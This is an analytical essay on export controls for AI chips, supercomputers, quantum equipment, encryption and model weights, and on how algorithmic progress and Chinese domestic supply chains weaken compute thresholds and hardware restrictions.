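In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out further checks for foundries and chip packaging companies in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). These companies must presume that an advanced logic chip is on the export control list unless they can show otherwise, for example because BIS has approved its designer. In November 2026, BIS reduced the ways to overcome this presumption. Holland & Knight note that designers from Israel and some other countries can't get the easier "authorized" status and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

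The main objection to relying on concentration is that it may not last, and controls give China a reason to end it. Chinese factories already make fairly advanced chips with older lithography machines by printing a layer in several passes, which adds cost and defects. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, but that it had not yet produced working chips. Sastry and colleagues accept that a separate Chinese supply chain would weaken controls, but they expect it to be very hard to build. China has already built a leading supercomputer, LineShine, from its own processors, though this isn't evidence that it can make AI chips in the numbers that Nvidia sells.

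### Six objects compared

Scores vary widely within both hardware and software, so the table applies the four tests to three kinds of each.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Few makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip | Low alone, high in a large data centre | High | High, in TPP | High |
| Exascale machine | Medium, at 16 to 42 megawatts | High | High, by peak or HPL | Medium, since China makes its own processors |
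| Quantum computer | Low, because it fits in a laboratory | High | Low, with no measure that suits every type | Medium, with few makers of some parts |
| Published algorithm | Low | None | Low | None |
| Source code | Low | Medium while private, none after publication | Low | Low |
| Model weights | Low | Medium while secure, none after release | Low | High for leading models, none after release |

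Quantum computers do worse than AI chips on three of the four tests. They fit in an ordinary laboratory, and counting their qubits can rank a weaker machine above a stronger one, as with ibm_boston and H2-1. The industry also has no equivalent of ASML or TSMC, because different types of machine need different parts. Even the special refrigerators are a choke point for only some designs.

A quantum computer is as excludable as a chip, since its owner can refuse people access. But exclusion would have to be stricter to work, because a spy agency could get a valuable key from a few hours or days on one code-breaking machine, while a company that wants to train a leading AI model needs thousands of chips for months.

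Software is much harder to control once it is published. Sastry and colleagues rate algorithms "medium" for concentration because AI companies keep some of their methods secret, but anyone who reads a published algorithm can use it. A government that wants to restrict software therefore has to act before publication, which raises free speech problems.

### Encryption controls

The US government has tried to restrict encryption methods since at least the 1970s, when, as Sastry and colleagues recount, it failed to limit access to RSA. Secrecy did not keep the method contained either. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, found an equivalent method in 1973, and the agency kept it secret until 1997, but three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently invented RSA in 1977.

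Until the end of 1996, the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, on the same list as missiles and tanks. American companies could generally export products with 40-bit keys but needed a licence for much longer ones. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, took eight days with about 120 computers to find the key protecting a message in the export version of the Netscape browser. Within the United States, Netscape could sell a browser with 128-bit keys, which have 3 × 10^26 times as many possible values.

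US export controls did not keep strong encryption inside the country. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Later, PGP's supporters printed the source code as books, which the rules did not restrict, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. In another case, the State Department decided that an engineer could freely export a textbook with encryption code in it, but not a floppy disk with the same code.

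By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. In January 2000, the US government dropped most of its export controls on encryption. Companies could export ordinary products with keys of any length after a review, and people who published source code usually only had to notify the government.

The controls still left millions of people using weak browsers for years. Many web servers kept supporting the weak export methods so that old browsers could connect, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them. Controls on software can thus weaken what law-abiding companies sell without stopping a determined foreign user from getting the strong version.

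### Code as speech

In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption method he had written. Officials told him he would need a licence. He sued, arguing that his source code was speech protected by the First Amendment to the US constitution.

A federal judge agreed in 1996, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court did too in May 1999, by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The licensing system let officials block publication in advance, with no firm deadline and no court review, and US law rarely allows such restrictions on speech.

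An appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. People often cite *Bernstein v. United States* as settling that code is speech, but the panel's ruling in that case never became a lasting precedent. A different appeals court issued that ruling, then withdrew it a few months later to rehear the case with more judges. The government then relaxed its rules, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003.

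This protection has limits. In 2001 a third appeals court upheld an order against a website that distributed a program for unlocking DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but allowed the restriction because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. Governments in the United States can therefore regulate code, but they need a better justification than they do for chips, because shipping a chip doesn't express an idea.

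It is unclear how this applies to model weights. Researchers learn from published weights, which favours protection. But nobody writes the weights by hand or reads them as text, and they are mainly used to run the model.

### Controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement tried to restrict another kind of software in December 2013. Companies such as Italy's Hacking Team had sold governments tools for breaking into phones and computers, and some buyers used them against journalists and dissidents. The members defined "intrusion software" roughly as software that avoids detection or defeats a device's protections, and also takes data or makes the device run someone else's instructions.

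They restricted the systems that create, deliver and control intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They exempted the software itself because otherwise the owner of an infected phone might break the law by crossing a border. The restriction on technology caused the trouble, because a researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product often has to explain how an attacker could exploit it, and that explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software.

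The United States proposed its own version in May 2015 and received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. That year HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers win prizes for revealing flaws, because of the legal difficulties. American officials shelved the proposal and reopened negotiations with the other Wassenaar members. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people share to report a flaw or respond to an attack. The United States published its rule in October 2021, nearly eight years after the original agreement.

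As with encryption, export controls on Hacking Team restricted the company's sales but did little to control the software itself. In 2015, someone broke into the company and put about 400 gigabytes of its files online, including source code. Italy revoked the company's general export licence in 2016, which forced it to seek permission for individual sales, but no licence could restrict the copies already online.

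### The control on model weights

In January 2025 the United States applied the same kind of control to AI models for the first time. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, also created entry 4E091 for model weights. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the entry covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It also covered some weights that companies produced abroad with chips based on American technology.

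The entry had two large exemptions. The first was for published weights, and would have covered Llama 3.1 405B because Meta released its weights. The second was for the weights of any closed model less powerful than the best published one. That exemption made sense, since there is little point in restricting a model when anyone can download a better one. But it also meant that each stronger open model would remove some closed models from control, even if BIS did not amend the entry.

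BIS would have struggled to track model weight files directly, so it enlisted the owners of hardware. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* lists warning signs for suppliers to look out for, including when a supplier provides computing services to help certain foreign companies train a model whose weights fall under 4E091. A cloud company can notice thousands of its chips working on one job for months, whereas customs officers cannot see a file leave the country.

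The control never took practical effect:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | The rule takes effect, with most duties starting later |
| 13 May 2025 | The Commerce Department announces that it will rescind the rule |
| 15 May 2025 | The main compliance date passes |
| 19 November 2026 | A new rule formally removes 4E091 |

The first and third dates come from GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told his officers not to enforce the rule. The control therefore remained in the regulations for 18 months without enforcement, and the law firm Pillsbury says companies had to judge for themselves how much risk to take. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". The rule therefore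 provides little evidence about whether a control on weights can work. The new rule restricts chips and remote access but has no control on weights, which shows which part of the old rule the government thought worth replacing.

The comparison with uranium is also weakest for model weights. Someone with a nuclear weapon design still needs enriched uranium, which is the hard part, whereas someone with a model's weights already has the result of the expensive training and can run the model on far less hardware than its developer needed to train it. For this reason, Sastry and colleagues call the release of weights a significant threat to controls on computing power.

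### Where software is the easier target

Software can be easier to regulate than hardware when users never get a complete, independent copy. The clearest case is a hosted model, which runs on the company's machines and sends users only its answers over the internet. The company can keep records, refuse certain requests, change the model for everyone at once, or close an account within seconds. By contrast, a chipmaker that regrets a sale has to find the chip and get it back. In July 2024, OpenAI began blocking access to its models from China. Some users get around such blocks through middlemen, but the company can still cut them off when it identifies them.

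Chip-design software is another case. Nobody can lay out billions of transistors by hand, so engineers describe what a chip should do, and the software arranges the circuits and checks them for errors. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens dominate the market. Their programs need licence keys to run, as well as regular updates and data about each foundry's process. Holland & Knight report that BIS clarified its controls on some of these keys in December 2024. A government that controls the keys can restrict a program that the customer already has.

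The United States tested this in May 2025, when it told the three companies to stop supplying China with certain design software. It reversed the order about five weeks later as part of a trade deal, too soon to show how long Chinese designers could have managed with the versions they had. Such controls can also be broken. In July 2025, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to supplying China's National University of Defense Technology, which had been on the Entity List since 2015, and to pay more than $140 million. As in chip smuggling, a listed buyer obtained the product under another name, but a software supplier can stop renewing the license keys once it discovers the deception.

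The last case is a closed model whose developer guards the weights well. A leading model may exist in only a few data centres, so there are far fewer places to protect than there are AI chips in the world. The size of the file also slows theft. A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each takes up 16 trillion bits, which a thief could copy in about four and a half hours over a line that carries a billion bits a second. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to a million bits a second, the same theft takes 185 days, which gives the security staff time to notice. Answers to users are mostly short pieces of text, so the service can remain usable under such a limit if the developer spreads the work over enough machines.

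Outsiders find it hard to judge how secure such weights are. In 2024, the research organisation RAND identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including bribing employees and taking the hardware. A traffic limit does not stop someone from carrying out a disk. A government that relies on closed weights therefore has to regulate the developer's security as well as its exports before the first theft occurs.

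## Whether controlling hardware controls what can be done

Governments can regulate chips more easily than files, but how much this limits what people can do depends on how fast developers learn to get the same result from fewer chips and how fast rival countries make their own. Both are happening, and either could make the regulation fail even if a government tracked every advanced chip in the world.

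### How quickly a fixed threshold loosens

Better methods and data reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given capability, which researchers call algorithmic progress. If it falls by a factor of g each year, a model that takes F operations to train today will take F/g^t in t years.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put g at about 6. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability score per model, on which GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. They then assumed that

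capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k is the value of extra computation and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in one family share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6. Only twelve models lie behind the estimate of k, and the plausible range for g runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

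Other estimates differ widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracks the model trained with the least computing power to reach each level of capability between 2023 and 2025. The median rate of progress is 16-fold a year and a weighted average is 60-fold. The author expects about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200. MIRI wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI, and fast progress makes that more urgent. An older estimate of 3-fold covers 2012 to 2023 and leaves out post-training, the refinement that follows a model's main training run. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.

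The table applies three of these rates to a run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the California and New York laws. The third column uses 760 H100s, about as many as a Chinese company can rent abroad before its supplier needs a licence under the remote-access rule. The last column uses one RTX 4090 gaming card. Both columns are based on a year of training at 40 percent of peak FP16 speed.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Computation needed in two years (FLOP) | Time until 760 H100s are enough | Time until one gaming card is enough |
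|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years | 9.2 years |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years | 5.6 years |
| 16-fold | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months | 3.6 years |

The last column extrapolates the trends much further than the data justify and ignores the card's small memory, but it gives a rough idea of when hardware limits would stop working altogether. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that these limits would probably become infeasible once a dangerous model can be trained on a single consumer chip.

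After two years at the 3-fold rate, a developer just under a fixed threshold can achieve with the same computation what would have taken nine times as much at the start. Capability grows with the logarithm of computation, so by the formula above, this ninefold gain adds 0.37 points, about a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. At the 6-fold rate, the two-year gain is 0.60 points, more than half of that distance.

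Ho and colleagues find that leading models have improved by about 0.55 points a year. Better methods alone would add about 0.3 points a year with training computation held constant. These figures suggest that a universal cap on training computation would cut the pace of improvement nearly in half, if methods kept improving as fast as before.

Some improvements in algorithms save more computation in large runs than in small ones, so a developer kept below a computing threshold would miss some of the gains. Epoch AI describes a comparison of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer needed about a sixth as much computation as the LSTM in small runs of 10^15 FLOP, and about a twenty-sixth as much in runs 30 times larger.

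Another source of efficiency is distillation, in which a small model is trained on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities and took 3 percent of the computation to train. But someone has to train the larger model first, so limiting everyone's hardware would make distillation less useful. If the limit applied to only one country, its developers could still distill models trained elsewhere.

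A fixed threshold also covers more models as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 81 will exceed 10^26. Regulators could then have far more models to supervise while missing smaller ones that are as capable as those the threshold was originally meant to cover. Limits set in physical qubits have a similar weakness, since the estimated number needed to break RSA-2048 fell 22-fold between 2019 and 2025.

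### More efficient methods also help the leaders

Algorithmic progress doesn't by itself cancel an advantage in hardware. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford a given capability. For example, training an image classifier to a standard level of accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that everyone gets more from the same budget, including the companies with the most chips, so those companies still reach new capabilities first.

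The lead can be expressed in time. Suppose one group of developers always has a tenth of another's computing power, and both use the same methods. Suppose also that both expand their training runs fourfold a year, the trend since 2010 according to Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*. The weaker group then trails by

ln(10) / ln(4 × g) years

which is 11 months if g is 3, about 9 months if it is 6 and 7 months if it is 16. A hundredfold disadvantage doubles these figures. Faster progress makes a hardware lead worth less, but even at 16-fold a year it is worth something.

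Whether those months are enough depends on the purpose of the control. A permanent lag can satisfy a government that wants its own companies to stay ahead, but a government that wants nobody to have a certain capability gets only a delay. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use the delay to prepare, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They doubt that this works as well in biotechnology, where attackers may have the advantage. A lead is also worth less on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better program today gains almost nothing.

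Barnett, who works at MIRI, wants governments to keep the option of a much stricter system, in which they would ban training above a threshold, gather all large groups of chips into monitored data centres and restrict research into more efficient methods. Restricting research is the hardest of these because it means controlling ideas. Barnett suggests regular interviews with researchers, which might be feasible while few people can advance the field, but he concedes that this would fail if AI systems did the research.

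He concentrates on training because a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run.

### The dispute over training thresholds

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She then headed the research lab at Cohere, which makes comparatively small models, and much of her evidence concerns small models that outperform large ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many weights.

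That example is weaker evidence about computation than it seems. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion. At six operations per weight and token, Llama 3 took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24, about five times as much. Llama 3 came out only seven months after Falcon 180B, so the example still fits the faster estimates of algorithmic progress.

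Hooker also objects that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26, and that the rules leave out details of how to count. She adds that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Dubach (2026), discussing a later essay of hers in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, makes the related point that scaling laws reliably predict how well a model does in pre-training, but not on real tasks. Hooker would replace the fixed number with one reset each year to a set percentile of new models, and combine it with other measures in a risk index.

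Heim and Koessler accept that training computation is a "very crude proxy" for risk. Like Sastry and colleagues, they defend it only as a first filter, and they want tests of the model to determine which precautions the model needs. Computation is useful as a filter because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet, and a cloud company can check it. The EU's rule works roughly this way.

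For that limited purpose, Heim and Koessler have the better argument. Hooker's index needs performance results, which are available only after training. A percentile would also cover the same share of models whether all of them were dangerous or none were. But Hooker is right that a fixed number becomes outdated, and Heim and Koessler agree that regulators must update it. It is hard to decide which way to move it, because lowering the threshold keeps up with better methods but burdens universities and start-ups, while raising it spares them but exempts more capable models.

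They thought post-training was unlikely to let a model skip several generations of growth in training. That looks less certain now, because reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, have made post-training far more important. In Ho and colleagues' data, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

Reasoning models also use much more computing power each time they answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a user could make a model below the threshold as capable as one above it by using more computing power for each answer. This has limits, and a GPT-4-level model probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times as much. But according to *Beyond Training* (2026), existing thresholds impose no duties on this extra computing. It lists three other ways around the thresholds: fine-tuning a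 smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding an already trained model.

Limits on chips don't have this gap. A rented H100 counts towards the 12 million TPP in the remote-access rule whether it is used to train a model or to answer questions. As models reason for longer when they answer, training thresholds therefore become weaker and access to chips matters more.

### LineShine and the supercomputer controls

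A different problem with export limits is that the buyer may learn to make the product. LineShine is the most prominent case. TOP500 lists the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center as the machine's builder but doesn't name the designer of its LX2 processor, and the chip's manufacturer is still unknown.

The machine's significance depends on the unnamed manufacturer of its chips. If a Chinese factory made them, China can produce at least 45,360 advanced processors for one machine with no foreign help beyond any foreign equipment in the factory. If a foreign factory made them, as TSMC has made chips for Huawei, the machine is evidence of a gap in the controls.

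Either way, the controls did not keep China from having the world's top-ranked supercomputer. Earlier US controls had also failed to prevent this. China's Tianhe-2 led the world rankings from 2013 with Intel processors, and in 2015 the US government refused to let Intel supply the chips for an upgrade. A year later, China's Sunway TaihuLight took first place with Chinese processors. In 2018, China upgraded Tianhe-2 with Chinese accelerators in place of Intel's.

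Without the controls, China would probably have kept buying American chips for some of its machines, as the Shenzhen centre did for Nebulae, which used Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs and ranked second in the world in 2010. But a new processor takes years to design, so Chinese engineers must have started on TaihuLight's well before the 2015 refusal. The controls seem to have strengthened an existing programme and given it guaranteed customers. They may also have delayed some machines, though outsiders can't measure the delay without knowing what the centres had planned.

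The performance penalty is small, with LineShine using about 17 percent more electricity than El Capitan for the same amount of HPL work. LineShine reached first place, but its cost is unknown and may have been very high. A weapons laboratory might accept a high cost because it needs only one such machine. Preventing nuclear weapons simulation was a main reason for the controls, and they seem to have done poorly at that.

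But first place on the TOP500 doesn't show that China can supply its AI companies. At FP16, LineShine equals about 11,000 H100s, or one H100 for every four LX2 processors. Matching Colossus 2 would take about 134 LineShines, with six million processors. They would need 5.7 gigawatts, four and a half times the power Colossus 2 has for its computing equipment. Chinese companies would instead use AI accelerators such as Huawei's, which are better for AI than the LX2.

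### Refrigerators for quantum computers

Chinese companies responded quickly to the quantum controls. ChinaTalk's *The Quantum Industrial Base*, an April 2026 interview with the co-author of a report on quantum supply chains, says that in two years China went from no suppliers of cryogenic equipment to more than the rest of the world combined. It presents the restrictions on dilution refrigerators, which cool superconducting qubits, as a cause.

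The dates only partly fit, because two years before the interview was the spring of 2024, when some European countries already had controls but the American rule of September 2024 was still several months away. RUSI's *Export Controls Accelerate China’s Quantum Supply Chain*, a 2025 guest commentary by Elias Huber, traces the groundwork to years of Chinese government support and to signs as early as 2018 that American controls were coming. By April 2025, one supplier in Hefei had a workshop assembling the refrigerators.

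According to Huber, Chinese suppliers already existed or were starting up, but laboratories preferred proven foreign equipment. Once laboratories could no longer rely on getting it, they had to work with local companies and help them improve. Without the controls, China would probably still have developed its own refrigerators, but more slowly and with fewer buyers. Huber also says that the controls disrupted Chinese research for a time, so they had some of the intended effect.

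The number of suppliers is also a poor measure of success, because it doesn't show how many refrigerators they sell, how cold these get or how reliable they are. ChinaTalk gives faster cooling as an example of what would matter more. A dilution refrigerator takes about 40 hours to cool down, which in practice limits a team to one test a week. With a refrigerator that cooled in 12 hours, a team could test once a day.

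Today's refrigerators may not decide who builds a code-breaking quantum computer. A machine with a million qubits will need new cooling, cabling and chips, which no country has yet. So blocking sales of current refrigerators denies China less than it seems, and China's success in copying them doesn't guarantee that it will lead in the next kind. Copying them does give Chinese engineers practice, which they might have gained more slowly if they had been able to buy from abroad.

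### Whether Chinese AI developers are short of chips

The best evidence that hardware controls limit anyone comes from AI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated at a conference in Beijing that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much computing power. He said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal of its own to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20 percent or less.

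These men have reasons to stress the shortage, since it excuses a weaker model and makes a good one more impressive. But their statements also help the case for the American controls, which is hardly in their interest, and the data support them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that in March 2025 China had about 15 percent of the total performance of the AI supercomputers it covered, and the United States had about 75 percent. That five-to-one ratio is lower than Lin's estimate, though the dataset covers only a small part of the world's capacity.

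The effect on the models is smaller. On Epoch AI's capability index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues, the best Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months between 2023 and the start of 2026. The formula for a tenfold disadvantage gives about the same lag at the fastest rate of progress, and a slightly longer one at 6-fold.

The match may be a coincidence. A company with few chips can put most of them into one training run, so its best model suffers less than its research or its service to customers. Chinese developers can also learn from American models through distillation. Some of the lag might exist even without controls, because American companies started earlier and have more money.

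Chinese regulators also caused some of the shortage. In 2025 they discouraged large companies from buying certain Nvidia chips that American rules allowed them to have, partly to help Chinese chipmakers. American controls therefore explain only part of the shortage, although without them Chinese companies could have stocked up on H100s in 2023, when Chinese regulators were not discouraging such purchases.

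Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that export controls alone will largely fail to slow China's AI, partly because of smuggling but more fundamentally because they focus on hardware, a focus it says the technology has outgrown. The seven-month lag supports this if success means keeping Chinese models well behind. But Lin's account of how little computing power his team had left for research is evidence that hardware still matters. The controls appear to have limited how much AI China can run and how many experiments its developers can do much more than they have limited how good its best model is.

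### What the controls cost

The most visible cost is lost sales. When the US government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. Its total revenue still grew because demand elsewhere was strong. A smaller company that sold mainly to Chinese laboratories might not recover so easily.

Restricting trade in quantum equipment also harms research, because the trade runs in both directions. The Chinese company Precilaser has sold nearly a hundred laser sets to Harvard, and Huber argues that Britain would harm its own researchers by shutting out such suppliers. He thinks the most important uses of quantum technology are probably more than ten years away and that Western companies are unlikely to lead in every part of it. If he is right, a country that cuts ties now could later lack access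 to the technology.

Supporters and critics of the controls disagree most about one drawback, the growth of rival supply chains. Supporters point out that China wanted to replace foreign chips long before the 2022 controls, so selling it chips would not have removed the incentive. In their view, the controls at least deny China good chips while it tries. Critics reply that government plans often fail for lack of customers, and that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers the customers they needed.

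Both arguments fit some of the evidence, and which is stronger probably depends on how hard the product is to make. Huber calls the quantum supply chain shallower and more dispersed than the one for semiconductors, and so easier to rebuild. Barnett notes that new chipmaking processes have taken decades to mature. A ban on refrigerators may therefore delay its targets by a few years, while a ban on lithography machines could delay them for much longer.

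Governments can't easily reverse this effect. Chinese laboratories that switched to local refrigerators now have suppliers who can repair them on site, whereas a foreign refrigerator might have to go back to Europe or the United States for repair. Some of these laboratories would stay with their local supplier even if the controls ended tomorrow.
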